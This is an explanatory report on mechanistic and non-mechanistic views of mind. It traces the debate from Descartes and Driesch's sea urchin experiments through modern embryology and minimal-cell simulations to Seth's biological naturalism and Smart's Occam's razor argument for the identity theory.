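# The mechanistic and non-mechanistic views of living minds, and the argument from Occam's razor

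## What do the mechanistic and non-mechanistic views claim?

The mechanistic view of mind, or mechanism, holds that everything a living mind does and undergoes results from its physical parts, their arrangement and the general laws of nature. On this view, a person who recognises a face, works out a sum or grieves for a friend is a very elaborate arrangement of ordinary matter, and a complete account of that matter would be a complete account of the person. Any view that denies this is non-mechanistic. Some non-mechanistic views add something to the matter, such as a soul, a life force or special laws for consciousness. Others add nothing but hold that living things do not work the way machines do.

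The dispute dates back at least to the seventeenth century. René Descartes, now remembered mainly for separating mind from body, was a thorough mechanist about bodies. In his *Treatise on Man* he wrote that even passion, memory and imagination "follow from the mere arrangement of the machine's organs", as the movements of a clock follow from its weights and wheels. He excluded only the conscious mind, which he took to be a separate, immaterial substance. His contemporary Thomas Hobbes thought the mind was mechanical too, as did Julien Offray de La Mettrie in *Man a Machine* (1748).

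Mechanists often support their view with Occam's razor, also called parsimony. This is the principle that, other things equal, we should prefer a theory that posits fewer things or kinds of thing. If a kitchen goes dark and we find a tripped fuse, we don't also suppose that the bulb has failed. But if the kitchen stays dark after we reset the fuse, other things are no longer equal, and we have reason to suspect the bulb again. Mechanists think the physical workings of the brain are enough to explain the mind. Many of their opponents think those workings leave consciousness unexplained, so that other things are not equal.

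### Three claims under one name

Someone who calls a living thing a mechanism may mean that it is physical, that it can be explained by its parts, or that it resembles a machine. People often treat these claims as the same, but someone can accept one and reject the next.

To claim that organisms are physical is to claim only that they are made entirely of matter. Physicalism extends this to the whole world. It is the view that everything is either physical or fixed by physical facts. ("Materialism" is a synonym here, and philosophers have some trouble saying exactly what "physical" means.) The philosopher Gertler illustrates the thesis in *Dualism*. If God had set in place all the basic entities of physics, with their properties, their locations and the laws that govern them, photosynthesis and the orbits of the planets would have followed without God doing anything more. Physicalists hold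 that the taste of a lemon drop would have followed in the same way.

The claim that parts explain wholes is about understanding as well as about what exists. Gertler gives the example of water, which takes the shape of its glass when lukewarm but keeps its own shape as an ice cube. Chemists explain the difference by the composition of the water molecules, the uneven charge across them, the forces this charge produces between them, and the effect of temperature on those forces. Anyone who follows the explanation stops wondering why the water behaves as it does. Gertler calls this kind of explanation structural and dynamical because it describes only how things fit together and how they change. It could fail even if organisms were made entirely of matter, because some wholes might behave in ways that no one could predict from any amount of knowledge about their parts.

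Whether living things resemble machines is also a separate question. A biologist can believe that chemistry explains a living cell and still think a clock is a poor comparison for it. A clock's gears exist before the clock does and stay the same when removed from it, whereas a cell makes and replaces its own parts, most of which do not last long outside it.

Anyone who holds the mechanistic view must accept the first two claims, for minds as well as bodies. The third claim gave the view its name, though many mechanists now use "machine" loosely, for any system whose parts and their interactions account for what it does. The laws must be *general*, meaning that they hold for all matter, in a stone as much as in a brain. Without this requirement, mechanism would exclude very little, because many modern dualists also believe that experience arises from the brain according to laws of nature,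 though they think these laws are additional to the general ones.

### What the other views add or deny

Dualism is the thesis that minds, or the felt qualities of experience, are something in addition to the physical. Its older form, substance dualism, posits an immaterial thing, a soul or mind, that has thoughts and feelings and might outlast the body. Gertler notes that theological concerns drove this version, including the need to explain how a soul could persist into an afterlife. Vitalism similarly holds that living things require a force or principle that non-living matter lacks, but a vitalist need not hold any particular view about consciousness.

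Most philosophers who argue for dualism today are property dualists. They hold that a person is a single physical thing, without a soul, that has two kinds of property, physical and felt. Gertler defines the position as the view that conscious experience is "neither constituted nor necessitated by structural-dynamic phenomena". In the picture above, God would have had to add psychophysical laws after finishing the physics. These are basic laws of nature that link physical states to experiences. One such law might link a certain pattern of activity in neurons to pain. There would be no deeper reason for the link, just as there may be no deeper reason for the strength of gravity.

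This position is more scientific than the word "dualism" suggests. According to Gertler, its defenders suppose that consciousness evolved, that it depends on the brain in a lawlike way, and that researchers should study it by gathering and systematising data. They accept the same neuroscience as physicalists but disagree with them about whether it could ever be complete. Even if one kind of neural activity always accompanied pain, a person could still wonder why it came with pain, or with any experience at all, whereas nobody who understands the molecules in a glass of water still wonders why they make up water. Philosophers call this apparent failure of physical description the explanatory gap.

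Dualists and physicalists also disagree about method. A brain scan can show that a stranger feels a tickle only because earlier subjects reported their tickles. On the dualist's view, a scientist who had never felt a tickle would not learn from the scan what one is like. Dualists think science will always need such first-person reports, while most physicalists think it could in principle eventually do without them. Gertler adds that if the dualists are right, consciousness is unusual, since people can understand photosynthesis without photosynthesising.

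Believers in strong emergence also add to the laws, from a different direction. They hold that when matter reaches a certain organisation, the whole acquires properties that do not follow, even in principle, from the parts and their laws. (A weakly emergent property does follow, however hard it may be to work out, and mechanists have no quarrel with it.)

Organicism is the non-mechanistic view that adds nothing nonphysical to the organism. Organicists deny that an organism is a set of independent parts put together. They hold that the parts depend on the whole for their character, and often for their existence, so an explanation that starts only from the parts leaves out how the whole affects them. An organicist can be a physicalist, so physicalism and mechanism are different theses, and an argument against souls is not by itself an argument against organicism.

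A few positions differ more drastically about what basically exists. Mørch (2023), in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness*, lists idealism and panpsychism alongside dualism as the main alternatives to physicalism. Idealism holds that mind is the basic reality and that matter depends on it. Panpsychism holds that matter's basic constituents have some very simple form of experience. The review *Illuminating consciousness* lists physicalism, idealism, dualism and dual-aspect monism as its four broad positions. Dual-aspect monism holds that the mental and the physical are two sides of one underlying reality.

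### Intelligence and experience

Intelligence is a mind's ability to perceive, remember, learn, plan, talk and solve problems. Experience is what it is like for a creature to see, hurt, feel or think. In practice the two occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

When a person's hand touches a stove flame, heat sets off nerve endings in the skin, impulses run up the arm to the spinal cord, the cord sends impulses back to the muscles, and the arm jerks away. Other signals reach the brain. The person looks at the burn, shouts, runs the cold tap and is more careful near that stove for years. A physiologist can hope to trace every step of this as one physical event causing another, and the person also feels pain.

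Someone may grant that nerves and muscles account for the entire sequence, including the shout and the later caution, and still hold that this does not explain why there was any pain. This person is a mechanist about intelligence but not about experience, as many property dualists are. Success in explaining or building intelligence therefore supports mechanism about intelligence, but any conclusion about experience needs a separate argument. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* makes the same distinction when it discusses whether increasingly competent AI systems might become conscious "as well as intelligent".

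Some experiences, such as self-awareness, love, and a sense that life has meaning, seem to belong to the whole mind and to none of its parts. This report calls them higher-order experiences, a term unrelated to the "higher-order theory" of consciousness in neuroscience. Critics of mechanism often appeal to them because no one supposes that a single neuron feels love.

In everyday speech, people do not sharply distinguish intelligence from experience. Graziano and Christian, in *Consciousness*, asked 202 members of the public, recruited online, to say in their own words what consciousness is. Most (89%) described it as taking in or possessing something, such as being aware or knowing, and 33% mentioned choosing or controlling actions. Only 16% explicitly mentioned subjective feeling or experience, which is what philosophers argue about, though some of those who wrote "awareness" may have meant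 it.

With the distinction in hand, the views sort as follows. The entries give the usual form of each; most have variants.

| View | What it adds or denies | Do physical parts and general laws account for intelligence? | Do they account for experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic view | Adds nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Substance dualism | Adds an immaterial mind or soul | Not entirely | No |
| Vitalism | Adds a life force | No, since living activity needs the force | Often no stated position |
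| Property dualism | Adds felt properties and psychophysical laws | Usually yes | No |
| Strong emergence | Adds properties that only certain wholes have | Depends on the version | Usually no |
| Panpsychism | Adds experience to basic matter | Usually yes | No |
| Organicism | Denies the machine model | Not from the parts alone | Not from the parts alone |

### Who holds which view

Mørch writes that most contemporary philosophers and theorists take consciousness to be purely physical, though a significant minority disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, an online poll of professional philosophers, a narrow majority (51.9%) accepted or leaned towards physicalism about the mind, while 32.1% accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism and 15.9% gave some other answer. These proportions had hardly changed since the first survey in 2009. The 2020 survey was sent to 7,685 people, of whom 1,785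 (23%) completed it. Most respondents were from the analytic tradition and more than half worked in the United States, so the results are weak evidence of what philosophers elsewhere think.

About a thousand of them also answered a more specific question about consciousness. Functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays in the system, had the most support, at 33.0%. Dualism had 22.0%, and the identity theory, which holds that an experience is a state of the brain, had 13.3%. Panpsychism had 7.5%, and eliminativism, which denies that consciousness as usually conceived exists, had 4.5%.

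Religion can account for only part of the non-physicalist vote. In the same survey, 556 philosophers chose non-physicalism and 335 chose theism, so at least 221 of the non-physicalists did not choose theism. Some physicalists also think consciousness is hard to explain. When asked whether there is a "hard problem" of consciousness, meaning a problem of why physical processes come with experience at all, 62.4% of respondents said yes, which is too many for all of them to be non-physicalists.

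The scientists show a similar but sharper pattern. Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues, in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, analysed answers from 166 consciousness researchers who attended the field's main annual conference in 2018 or 2019. Most were neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers, and about 39% were graduate students. About two-thirds (67.3%) thought that a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness was possible, and about as many (67.5%) thought that explaining all the functional and behavioural properties would still leave something out. At least about a third must therefore have held both views.

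That is not necessarily inconsistent. A researcher may believe that experience depends on the brain's biology and not merely on its functions, in which case a full account of the functions would leave something out but a full account of the biology would not. Francken and colleagues caution that the question about functions was ambiguous and that respondents may have read it in several ways. In the same survey, 67.1% thought that machines have or could have consciousness. A smaller share of the philosophers, 39.2%, accepted in 2020 that some future AI systems would be conscious, and 3.4% said that existing systems were. Both polls predate the current generation of AI.

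Among the general public, the non-mechanistic view is much more common, at least in the United States. *Religious and spiritual beliefs* (Smith, Cooperman and colleagues, 2025) reports from a Pew Research Center survey of 2023–24 that 86% of American adults believe humans have a soul or spirit in addition to a physical body. Only 19% say that the natural world is all there is. The 86% probably includes people who are not substance dualists. A third of atheists say they believe in a soul, while 80% of atheists say there is nothing beyond the natural world, so at least one atheist in eight holds both views and presumably uses "soul" to mean something within the natural world. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Graziano and Christian asked people to describe consciousness in their own words, about 10% described it as mystical or beyond the physical, and just 6% mentioned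 the brain or neurons.

In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, Metzgar, Lombrozo and Graziano (2025) asked laypeople whether consciousness and digestion each consist of something physical, whether the physical basis is necessary and sufficient for each, and whether each interacts with the physical world. Participants generally treated digestion as physical, but their judgments about consciousness were mixed. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul tended to give non-physical answers about consciousness. Metzgar and colleagues do not think such beliefs can be taken at face value as evidence about consciousness, but they do think a theory of consciousness has to explain them.

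## Did biology show that living things are machines?

The laypeople whom Metzgar and colleagues questioned generally took digestion to be physical, but two hundred years ago educated people still argued about whether such processes were. McLaughlin (2003), in *Vitalism and emergence*, traces modern vitalism to a rejection of Descartes's claim that plants, animals and human bodies are kinds of machine. Georg Ernst Stahl, an early vitalist, held that a living body contains an irreducible component that animates it. By the start of the nineteenth century researchers were applying Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry to the body, and the dispute narrowed to whether chemistry could explain metabolism, respiration and fermentation. By the end of the century the mechanists seemed to be winning on all three. Vitalism then had a revival that lasted well into the 1930s and owed much to one biologist's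 experiments on sea urchins.

### Driesch's half-embryos

Two German biologists, August Weismann and Wilhelm Roux, gave a thoroughly mechanistic explanation of how a round, almost featureless egg turns into an animal. They supposed that the egg's nucleus holds an intricate structure, that each cell division distributes different pieces of it, and that each cell's piece determines what the cell becomes. In 1888 Roux tested this by killing one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle. The surviving cell grew into half an embryo, like a whole one cut down the middle.

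Hans Driesch agreed with Roux and in 1891 set out to confirm his result with sea urchins in Naples. Kearl's *The Potency of the First Two Cleavage Cells in Echinoderm Development* describes the procedure. Driesch put about a hundred two-celled embryos into a small tube of sea water and shook it hard for about five minutes. Each batch yielded only about ten separated cells. After several rounds he had around fifty, of which thirty survived the first divisions.

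If Roux was right, each cell had only half of the structure and should have built half a larva. At first this seemed to be happening. Each cell divided as it would have beside its partner, and by evening it had produced an open half-sphere of about two hundred cells. But the rim had begun to curl inwards, and by the next morning a small closed sphere was swimming in the dish. Driesch still expected it to grow half a gut, but it grew a whole one and then became a complete larva, normal except in size.

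He later pressed embryos between glass plates, so that the cells divided in a flat sheet and the nuclei ended up beside the wrong neighbours. On Roux's theory this should have scrambled the larvae, but they came out normal. *Squeezing the Conditions of Specification*, from Oxford University Press, quotes Driesch's conclusion that the "relative position of a blastomere within the whole" probably determines what it will become. (A blastomere is one of the first cells of an embryo.)

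These results refuted one particular machine, but Driesch went on to argue that they refuted every possible machine. He defined a machine broadly, as any typical arrangement of physical and chemical parts that produces a typical effect. A piece taken from one side of the embryo can build a whole larva, so if such a machine builds the larva, that piece must contain the complete machine. Equal pieces taken from slightly further along must contain it too, as must many smaller pieces. Because all these pieces overlap, a given speck of the embryo would have to be one component in the first machine, a different component in the second, and so on almost without end. Driesch thought this absurd. He argued that a machine with a definite three-dimensional layout cannot remain the same machine when someone removes or rearranges its parts at will.

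He concluded that something other than a physical arrangement directs development, and he named it "entelechy", a word borrowed from Aristotle. Entelechy took up no space and was not a form of energy. He supposed that it acted by temporarily holding back physical changes that would otherwise have happened.

Driesch admitted that he had reached entelechy by exclusion. The biologist J. Arthur Thomson saw the danger in this, though he had little sympathy for mechanism and answered "Neither" to the question "Mechanism or Vitalism?" In his Gifford lecture *The Uniqueness of Life*, written around 1919, he regretted the human tendency "to regard evidence against one theory as evidence in favour of another". The inference works only if there are no other candidates, and Driesch had excluded just the machines he could imagine, all of which depended on a fixed layout.

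### Loeb's chemistry

The physiologist Jacques Loeb, the most determined mechanist of the period, also worked on sea urchins. In 1899 he reported that he had produced normal larvae from unfertilised eggs. He had started their development, as sperm normally would, by soaking the eggs for a while in sea water with an altered balance of salts and then returning them to ordinary sea water.

Loeb also studied tropisms, which are automatic movements towards or away from a stimulus. Certain caterpillars climb to the tips of branches in spring, where the young leaves are. Loeb found that they were moving towards light, though an observer might think they knew where to find food. When he put them in a glass tube with the food at the darker end, they gathered at the bright end and starved. The Embryo Project's article *The Mechanistic Conception of Life, by Jacques Loeb* describes how he used both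 lines of work in his 1912 book to argue that physics and chemistry could explain some of the most perplexing facts about organisms, and that vitalists had nothing useful to add.

Loeb's experiments were good evidence against the idea that the sperm brought a spark of life to the egg, but they did not answer Driesch. A salt solution might start development, but Loeb's promising method could not yet explain how the egg then puts a gut in one place and a skeleton in another, or how half an embryo does the same. In 1919 Thomson could still write that nobody had given a mechanistic answer to any biological question. He offered muscle as an example, since physiologists knew a lot about the chemistry, heat and electricity of muscles but could not say how one contracts. In the 1950s, researchers worked out that muscles contract when two sets of protein filaments slide past each other.

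### How embryologists explained the same facts

The conclusion that Driesch thought absurd turned out to be close to the truth. Nearly every cell of an embryo carries a complete copy of the genome, so any piece of the embryo contains the full set of genes. Even overlapping pieces can each contain the full set, because the genes are copied in each cell and not laid out across the embryo. Which genes a cell uses depends on the signals it receives, which depend on its position. The same cell can therefore help make gut in one embryo and skin in another.

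To explain how a cell's position affects it, the biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed in the 1960s that cells respond to the concentration of a chemical signal, called a morphogen, that spreads from a source. In a simple version, the concentration at distance *x* from the source is *C*(*x*) = *C*₀e^(−*x*/λ), where *C*₀ is the concentration at the source and λ sets how gradually it falls. If cells make one tissue above a threshold *T* and another below it, the boundary lies at *x* = λ ln(*C*₀/*T*).

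This helps explain position but makes Driesch's small larvae harder to explain. If an embryo is 100 micrometres long and the boundary is 50 micrometres from the source, each tissue gets half. If the embryo were only 50 micrometres long and nothing else changed, the boundary would be at its far end and the second tissue would never form. For the proportions to stay the same, λ or some other quantity has to change with the size of the embryo.

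*Embryonic scaling* (Timoshina and Zaraisky, 2026) reviews what is known about how embryos of different sizes keep the same proportions. Alan Turing had shown that chemicals which react and diffuse can form patterns without a prior layout, but these patterns do not automatically shrink with the embryo. Mathematical analysis shows that a closed system of this kind can keep its proportions only if at least one component varies with size. Researchers have since found such components in sea urchins, including two protein-cutting enzymes, Span and Bp10, which adjust a gradient that helps set the larva's proportions. In the frog *Xenopus*, an enzyme called Mmp3 has a similar effect. The ability to scale is also useful outside the laboratory, since *Xenopus* embryos from a single clutch can differ by up to 38% in diameter, and so more than twofold in volume, and still grow into well-proportioned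 tadpoles.

Driesch also argued from the shape of the larval skeleton. It has an elaborate form but consists of a single material, and he thought chemistry could explain only differences of material. Sea urchin researchers later found that a signalling protein called Nodal controls where the embryo produces two further signals, which guide the cells that build the skeleton. *A deuterostome origin of the Spemann organiser* describes an experiment in which activating the Nodal pathway on two opposite sides of one embryo produced a larva with two skeletons.

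Suzuki, Yaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the regulative development and molecular mechanisms of identical sea urchin twins*, revisited the original experiment with modern tools and a Japanese species of urchin. They found that the half-embryo first forms a flat plate, whose edges then rise into a cup and close into a sphere. The closing depends on contractile filaments inside the cells and on junctions that hold the cells together. When the researchers blocked the assembly of one of these filaments, every half-embryo stopped at the cup stage, whereas more than 90% of untreated half-embryos became spheres. When they suppressed a protein associated with the junctions, 8% of half-embryos became spheres on time, compared with 82% of controls.

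When the cup closes, its rim brings the future front and rear ends of the animal together, but about six hours later they are back on opposite sides. Suzuki and colleagues marked the cells that would normally have formed the front. In 79% of half-embryos, these cells ended up on the side of the body because a new front had formed elsewhere. When they blocked a signalling pathway that intact embryos also use, the marked cells stayed at the front. So the recovery that Driesch thought needed a guiding agent proceeds by steps that an experimenter can stop one at a time.

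The cases where embryos fail to recover from being divided are just as informative. Timoshina and Zaraisky note that if the upper and lower cells of an eight-celled sea urchin embryo are separated, the two halves do not behave like small embryos. Comb jelly embryos cannot make up for lost cells even at the two-cell stage. An uneven distribution of chemicals in the egg explains why some cuts are harmless and others are not, whereas the idea of entelechy gives no reason for the difference.

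Biologists abandoned entelechy long before they could explain Driesch's result, which had inspired the idea. Suzuki and colleagues write that the molecular mechanisms behind the result were still poorly understood when they began their study, more than 130 years after Driesch obtained it. Biologists gave up entelechy because they could not derive experiments from it, while they kept solving other problems with biochemistry and genetics.

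### From life to mind

Many mechanists think we should now treat the mind in the same way. The philosopher Andrew Melnyk gives a careful version of the argument in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind* (2007), published by Internet Infidels. He argues that there is strong evidence that chemical, biological, geological, meteorological and astronomical phenomena are all physical or physically realised, and that this is some evidence, though not proof, that mental phenomena are too. If botanists found that every non-carnivorous plant works by biochemistry, they would have a reason to expect the same of carnivorous plants before examining any.

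Melnyk responds to the objection that rocks and kidneys were always likely to be physical, whereas minds are different. He argues that the earlier results seem likely only in hindsight. Each kind of rock or animal could have been made of its own unique matter, and Aristotle thought that the heavens and the earth had different basic constituents. The discovery that so many things share the same foundations was surprising, and Melnyk thinks it should therefore count as some evidence about minds.

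David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for arguing that experience is not physical, had already challenged the comparison with life in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995). Vitalists, he wrote, doubted that physical mechanisms could perform the functions associated with life, such as reproduction and adaptation. They agreed that these functions were what needed explaining, so their doubts faded once biologists found the mechanisms. Experience is different, he argued, because even if neuroscientists explained every function the brain performs, they would still not have explained why experience accompanies those functions.

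The history mostly supports Chalmers. Driesch's entire argument concerned what a machine could build. Thomson separated vitalism from questions about the mind, and remarked that the problem of vitalism would remain in a world that contained only people and plants. But the philosopher Brian Garrett argued in 2006 that the analogy between vitalism and present-day doubts about consciousness has some merit, and that it should make us sceptical of those doubts.

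Melnyk and Chalmers disagree most basically about what an experience is. Melnyk counts something as physical if it plays a certain role and physical parts fill that role. A kidney is whatever filters blood, and an ache in the shoulder might be an internal representation of damage there. If that is what aches are, explaining the function explains the ache, and biology's track record applies to experience as well as to kidneys. Chalmers denies that aches are like kidneys in this way. Biology's successes cannot settle the matter, because in all of them both sides already agreed that an account of structure and function would be complete.

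The successes are also less numerous than they look. Once chemists had shown that ordinary matter consists of the same few elements, it was not very surprising that each new species of beetle did too, so the species don't count as independent tests. Still, the record is good evidence that whatever the brain *does* has a physical explanation, because past doubts about mechanism were of exactly this kind and usually proved wrong. It is much weaker evidence about experience, but it gives some reason to distrust our sense of what physics could never explain, since able scientists have been confident about that before. Thomson once dismissed the idea that anyone would describe development in terms of mechanics as "a mere impious opinion", according to *Chemical embryology*, a historical text hosted by UNSW Embryology.

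### Critics who do not want a life force

Several present-day critics reject vitalism but still deny that organisms are machines, though they do not all dispute the same claim. Besides physical composition and explanation by parts, some dispute computability, the claim that a computer could in principle reproduce everything an organism does.

The philosopher Daniel Nicholson makes the most modest case. In *Is the Cell Really a Machine?* (2019) he draws on techniques that let researchers watch single molecules inside living cells. Much of what looks like fixed machinery in textbook diagrams is in flux. Cellular structures continually dissolve and re-form, and many protein complexes have no fixed set of components. Molecular transport uses random jostling, and genetically identical cells in identical conditions behave differently. Nicholson argues that biologists therefore cannot explain a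 cell as engineers explain a device, in terms of parts with set shapes and jobs. He accepts that cells are physical, and his argument does not depend on their being uncomputable. It is a serious objection to the comparison with a clock, but a mechanist who uses "machine" loosely can accept all the observations, since jostling molecules are physical parts that obey general laws.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen went further in *Life Itself* (1991). He argued that whatever makes or repairs a component of an organism is itself a product of the organism, whereas a factory's product is made by something outside it. He believed that no computer model could fully capture a system closed in this way. He took organisms to be material, but denied that an account of their separate parts could explain them.

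Jaeger, in *The Cyborg Myth*, restates the argument using a diagram of the cell by the biochemist Jan-Hendrik Hofmeyr. The diagram shows three processes: the cell makes chains of amino acids, the chains fold into working proteins, and the cell maintains the internal conditions, such as acidity and salt levels, that folding requires. Folded proteins drive the making of chains and maintain the internal conditions, so each process needs the others to be running already. Jaeger infers that nobody can list in advance all the states a cell might enter, and that a simulation will always miss some. He insists that this involves "no vitalistic life-giving force" and is compatible with all known laws of physics. He therefore accepts physical composition but rejects computability. He also rejects explanation by parts, because the internal conditions belong to the cell as a whole.

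The step from circularity to uncomputability is doubtful. Programmers routinely simulate systems in which each quantity depends on all the others, by giving every quantity a starting value and updating them together in small steps. Jaeger writes that Rosen proved the result mathematically, but also calls it a conjecture and says it has caused much controversy. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a way of expressing Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a standard formal model of computation, which suggests closure and computability are compatible. Even if no computer could calculate what an organism does, its parts and the general laws might still determine it, and it would then be a mechanism in the sense that matters here.

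### A cell in a computer

The most direct evidence comes from a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made it by cutting a natural bacterium's genome down to 493 genes, little more than it needs to grow and divide. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has over 4,000. The cell is simple enough for a simulation to include most of its known chemistry.

Zane Thornburg, Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues published the first such model in 2022, as *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*. It covered metabolism, DNA replication, the production and breakdown of RNA, protein production, and growth. A version that treated the cell's contents as evenly mixed simulated a whole cell cycle, while a three-dimensional version simulated about twenty minutes. The simulated cells doubled their contents in about the same time as real ones. The model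 also produced lifetimes for the RNA molecules, and the researchers could check its pattern of DNA replication against laboratory measurements.

*Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2025) presents the group's fuller model, which follows the cell in three dimensions through its full cycle of roughly 100 minutes. The simulated cell grows, copies and separates its chromosomes, and divides in two. The model reproduces the measured doubling time, RNA lifetimes, numbers of ribosomes (the structures that assemble proteins) and spread of protein levels. It also matches the measured ratio of DNA near the point where copying starts to that near the point where it ends. Chance events make the simulated cells differ slightly from one another, as real cells do.

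The researchers supplied much of this themselves. For the first model, they took the cell's shape and the positions of its ribosomes from electron microscope images. In the second, they used images of real cells to constrain how the membrane grew, so the model did not independently predict the cell's changing shape. The reaction rates came from experiments and estimates, not from fundamental physics. The models could not include what the products of some genes do, because those genes had no known function.

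Even so, the models are evidence against a simple version of the argument from circularity. A simulated ribosome makes proteins, some of those proteins go into new ribosomes, and the program still runs. The models do not refute Jaeger's more careful claim. Their reaction rates are those of correctly folded proteins, so they assume the folding that completes his loop rather than simulating it. He is also mainly concerned with new behaviour that nobody could have listed beforehand, and one cell cycle of a pared-down bacterium in a steady environment offers few opportunities for that. The models do show that, for this cell, known parts and measured rates are enough to reproduce much of the behaviour of the whole.

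### Levin and Seth

The biologist Michael Levin thinks both sides are mistaken. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, he complains that people who say organisms are not machines rarely define "machine". They may mean the dull machines of the twentieth century, today's devices, or anything that engineers might ever build. He would largely accept that life is unlike the machines we have made so far, but he expects that to change soon. He sees no reason why only evolution should be able to make minds, since cells contain "the same kind of matter that engineers can manipulate".

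Levin rejects explanation by parts for everything, including machines. He cites findings that small networks of interacting chemicals can learn, and says that even simple algorithms have abilities their designers did not expect. In his view, no formal model captures all that an organism or a machine can do, so calling something a machine is a proposal about which tools to use on it. Treating the body as a machine works for an orthopaedic surgeon but not for a psychotherapist. This is sensible advice for a laboratory, but it partly changes the subject, because the surgeon and the therapist can both be right about their tools whether or not the patient's physical parts determine everything about the patient.

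In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He calls this view biological naturalism and rejects any "neo-vitalistic magic". He accepts physical composition and hopes to explain consciousness in terms of mechanisms. He denies that computation is enough for consciousness, which is a different claim from Jaeger's. A program might predict a storm perfectly, but "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer". Similarly, a perfect simulation of a brain might reproduce everything the brain does and still have no experience.

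Seth's positive case starts from the idea that perception is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals. When the signals come from inside the body, the guesses mainly help keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks this explains why emotions feel good or bad, while sights have shape and location. The need to stay alive extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. Some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, but Seth argues that there may be no clear line between what a brain does and what it is made of.

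The best-known argument on the other side is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour would never change, and it is hard to believe that their experience would fade without their noticing. Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block's reply that this argument is circular, because if the material matters, experience would change during the replacement whether or not the person noticed. Seth adds that exact replacements may be impossible because neurons also communicate through nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon device would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

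These details make silicon copies of brains less plausible, but they don't show that metabolism matters to experience. A neuron's upkeep might affect its firing, and so affect behaviour, without contributing anything further to what the person feels. Seth's account of emotion is more relevant, because it connects a feature of living things to a feature of experience. But a critic can ask why regulating blood pressure should feel like anything. Seth expects this sense of mystery to dissolve, much as the mystery of life did, as scientists learn to explain, predict and control the properties of consciousness. He calls the analogy "admittedly imperfect" and cites Chalmers for an objection to it.

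## How does the Occam's razor argument run?

Biology's successes support mechanism about what a brain does better than they support mechanism about what a person feels. Occam's razor offers a way to extend mechanism to feelings as well. The classic version of the argument is in J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Smart asked what people are reporting when they say they have a yellowish-orange after-image, the patch of colour that lingers after a bright light. He wanted to avoid the answer that they are reporting something irreducibly mental, mainly because of Occam's razor.

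Smart did not number his steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. Science increasingly shows that organisms, including people, are physico-chemical mechanisms.
2. If sensations were something over and above brain processes, they would be the one exception, and they would need basic laws of their own.
3. No philosophical argument compels us to accept this exception.
4. Dualism and the theory that sensations are brain processes fit the facts equally well.
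5. When two theories fit the facts equally well and no other argument decides between them, we should prefer the simpler one.
6. So we should hold that sensations are brain processes.

Smart supported the claim about organisms by comparing biology to radio engineering. He thought both stood in the same relation to physics, since a radio engineer has to know how the parts of a radio fit together but needs no physics beyond electromagnetism. The premise is partly a prediction that human behaviour will eventually be explained mechanistically, and Smart called this stage of his case "largely a confession of faith". He spent most of the paper answering eight objections to the idea that a sensation could be a brain process, to show that nothing compels us to be dualists. The argument from simplicity works only if those answers are right.

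Whether the two theories fit the facts equally well depends on the kind of dualism. Smart's opponent is the epiphenomenalist, who holds that brain processes cause experiences but that experiences cause nothing. An epiphenomenalist expects the same behaviour and brain recordings as Smart does, so Smart concluded that no conceivable experiment could decide between their views. Descartes thought that the soul moves the body, which ought to make some difference to what happens in the brain, so premise 4 does not cover a dualist like him.

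Smart also knew of a more economical theory than his own. On a behaviourist view he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, someone who says "I am in pain" is giving a sophisticated sort of wince, not reporting anything. Smart liked this view because it left no sensations to account for, but he gave it up because it seemed to him that people do report something. His colleague U. T. Place had made the same choice. In a 1954 paper included in his *Collected Papers on Brain, Mind and Consciousness* (1969), Place wrote that parsimony would probably favour a purely behavioural account of consciousness if there were no decisive arguments either way, but he thought there were good arguments against it. Both men rejected the most economical theory because it left out something they thought was there, and dualists reject Smart's theory for the same kind of reason.

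### Laws that dangle

Smart took the phrase "nomological danglers" from the philosopher Herbert Feigl. ("Nomological" means having to do with laws of nature.) The laws of physics connect physical events to one another. If epiphenomenalism is true, an experience is connected to those events only by a psychophysical law that links it to a brain process. The experience "dangles" because it has no effects of its own. Smart found these psychophysical laws as hard to believe in as the danglers themselves.

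He was comparing them with laws such as Coulomb's, which gives the force between two electric charges as *F* = *kq*₁*q*₂/*r*², where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *r* is the distance between them and *k* is a constant. Coulomb's law involves few quantities and holds for charged particles everywhere. A basic law about toothache would relate an ache to a pattern involving perhaps billions of neurons, each containing an enormous number of particles. Physicists do have laws about large collections, such as the law relating the pressure of a gas to its temperature, but these follow from laws about the molecules, whereas the law about toothache would not follow from any other law. It would also apply only to structures that look like elaborate control devices, which steer a body by correcting its errors, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room.

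Smart considered the reply that physicists have discovered basic laws of a new type before. For example, nobody could have derived the laws of electricity and magnetism from Newton's mechanics. He agreed that physicists would probably find more such laws, but he expected them to concern simple constituents, whatever particles were "then in vogue".

This complaint is partly about how many laws dualists need and partly about how complicated each one would be. A dualist could meet the worry about number by finding one compact law that covers every experience, as Coulomb's law covers every pair of charges. Chalmers has suggested a way to meet the worry about complexity, in which experiences are built from much simpler ingredients that basic laws link to the basic entities of physics. Smart concedes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, that this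 proposal avoids his worry to some extent, but adds that it amounts to "a rather interesting panpsychism". His generalisation about laws also has a limited basis, because physicists found the known basic laws by studying matter in general, without asking about experience. A dualist can say that experience is exactly where we should expect a different kind of law.

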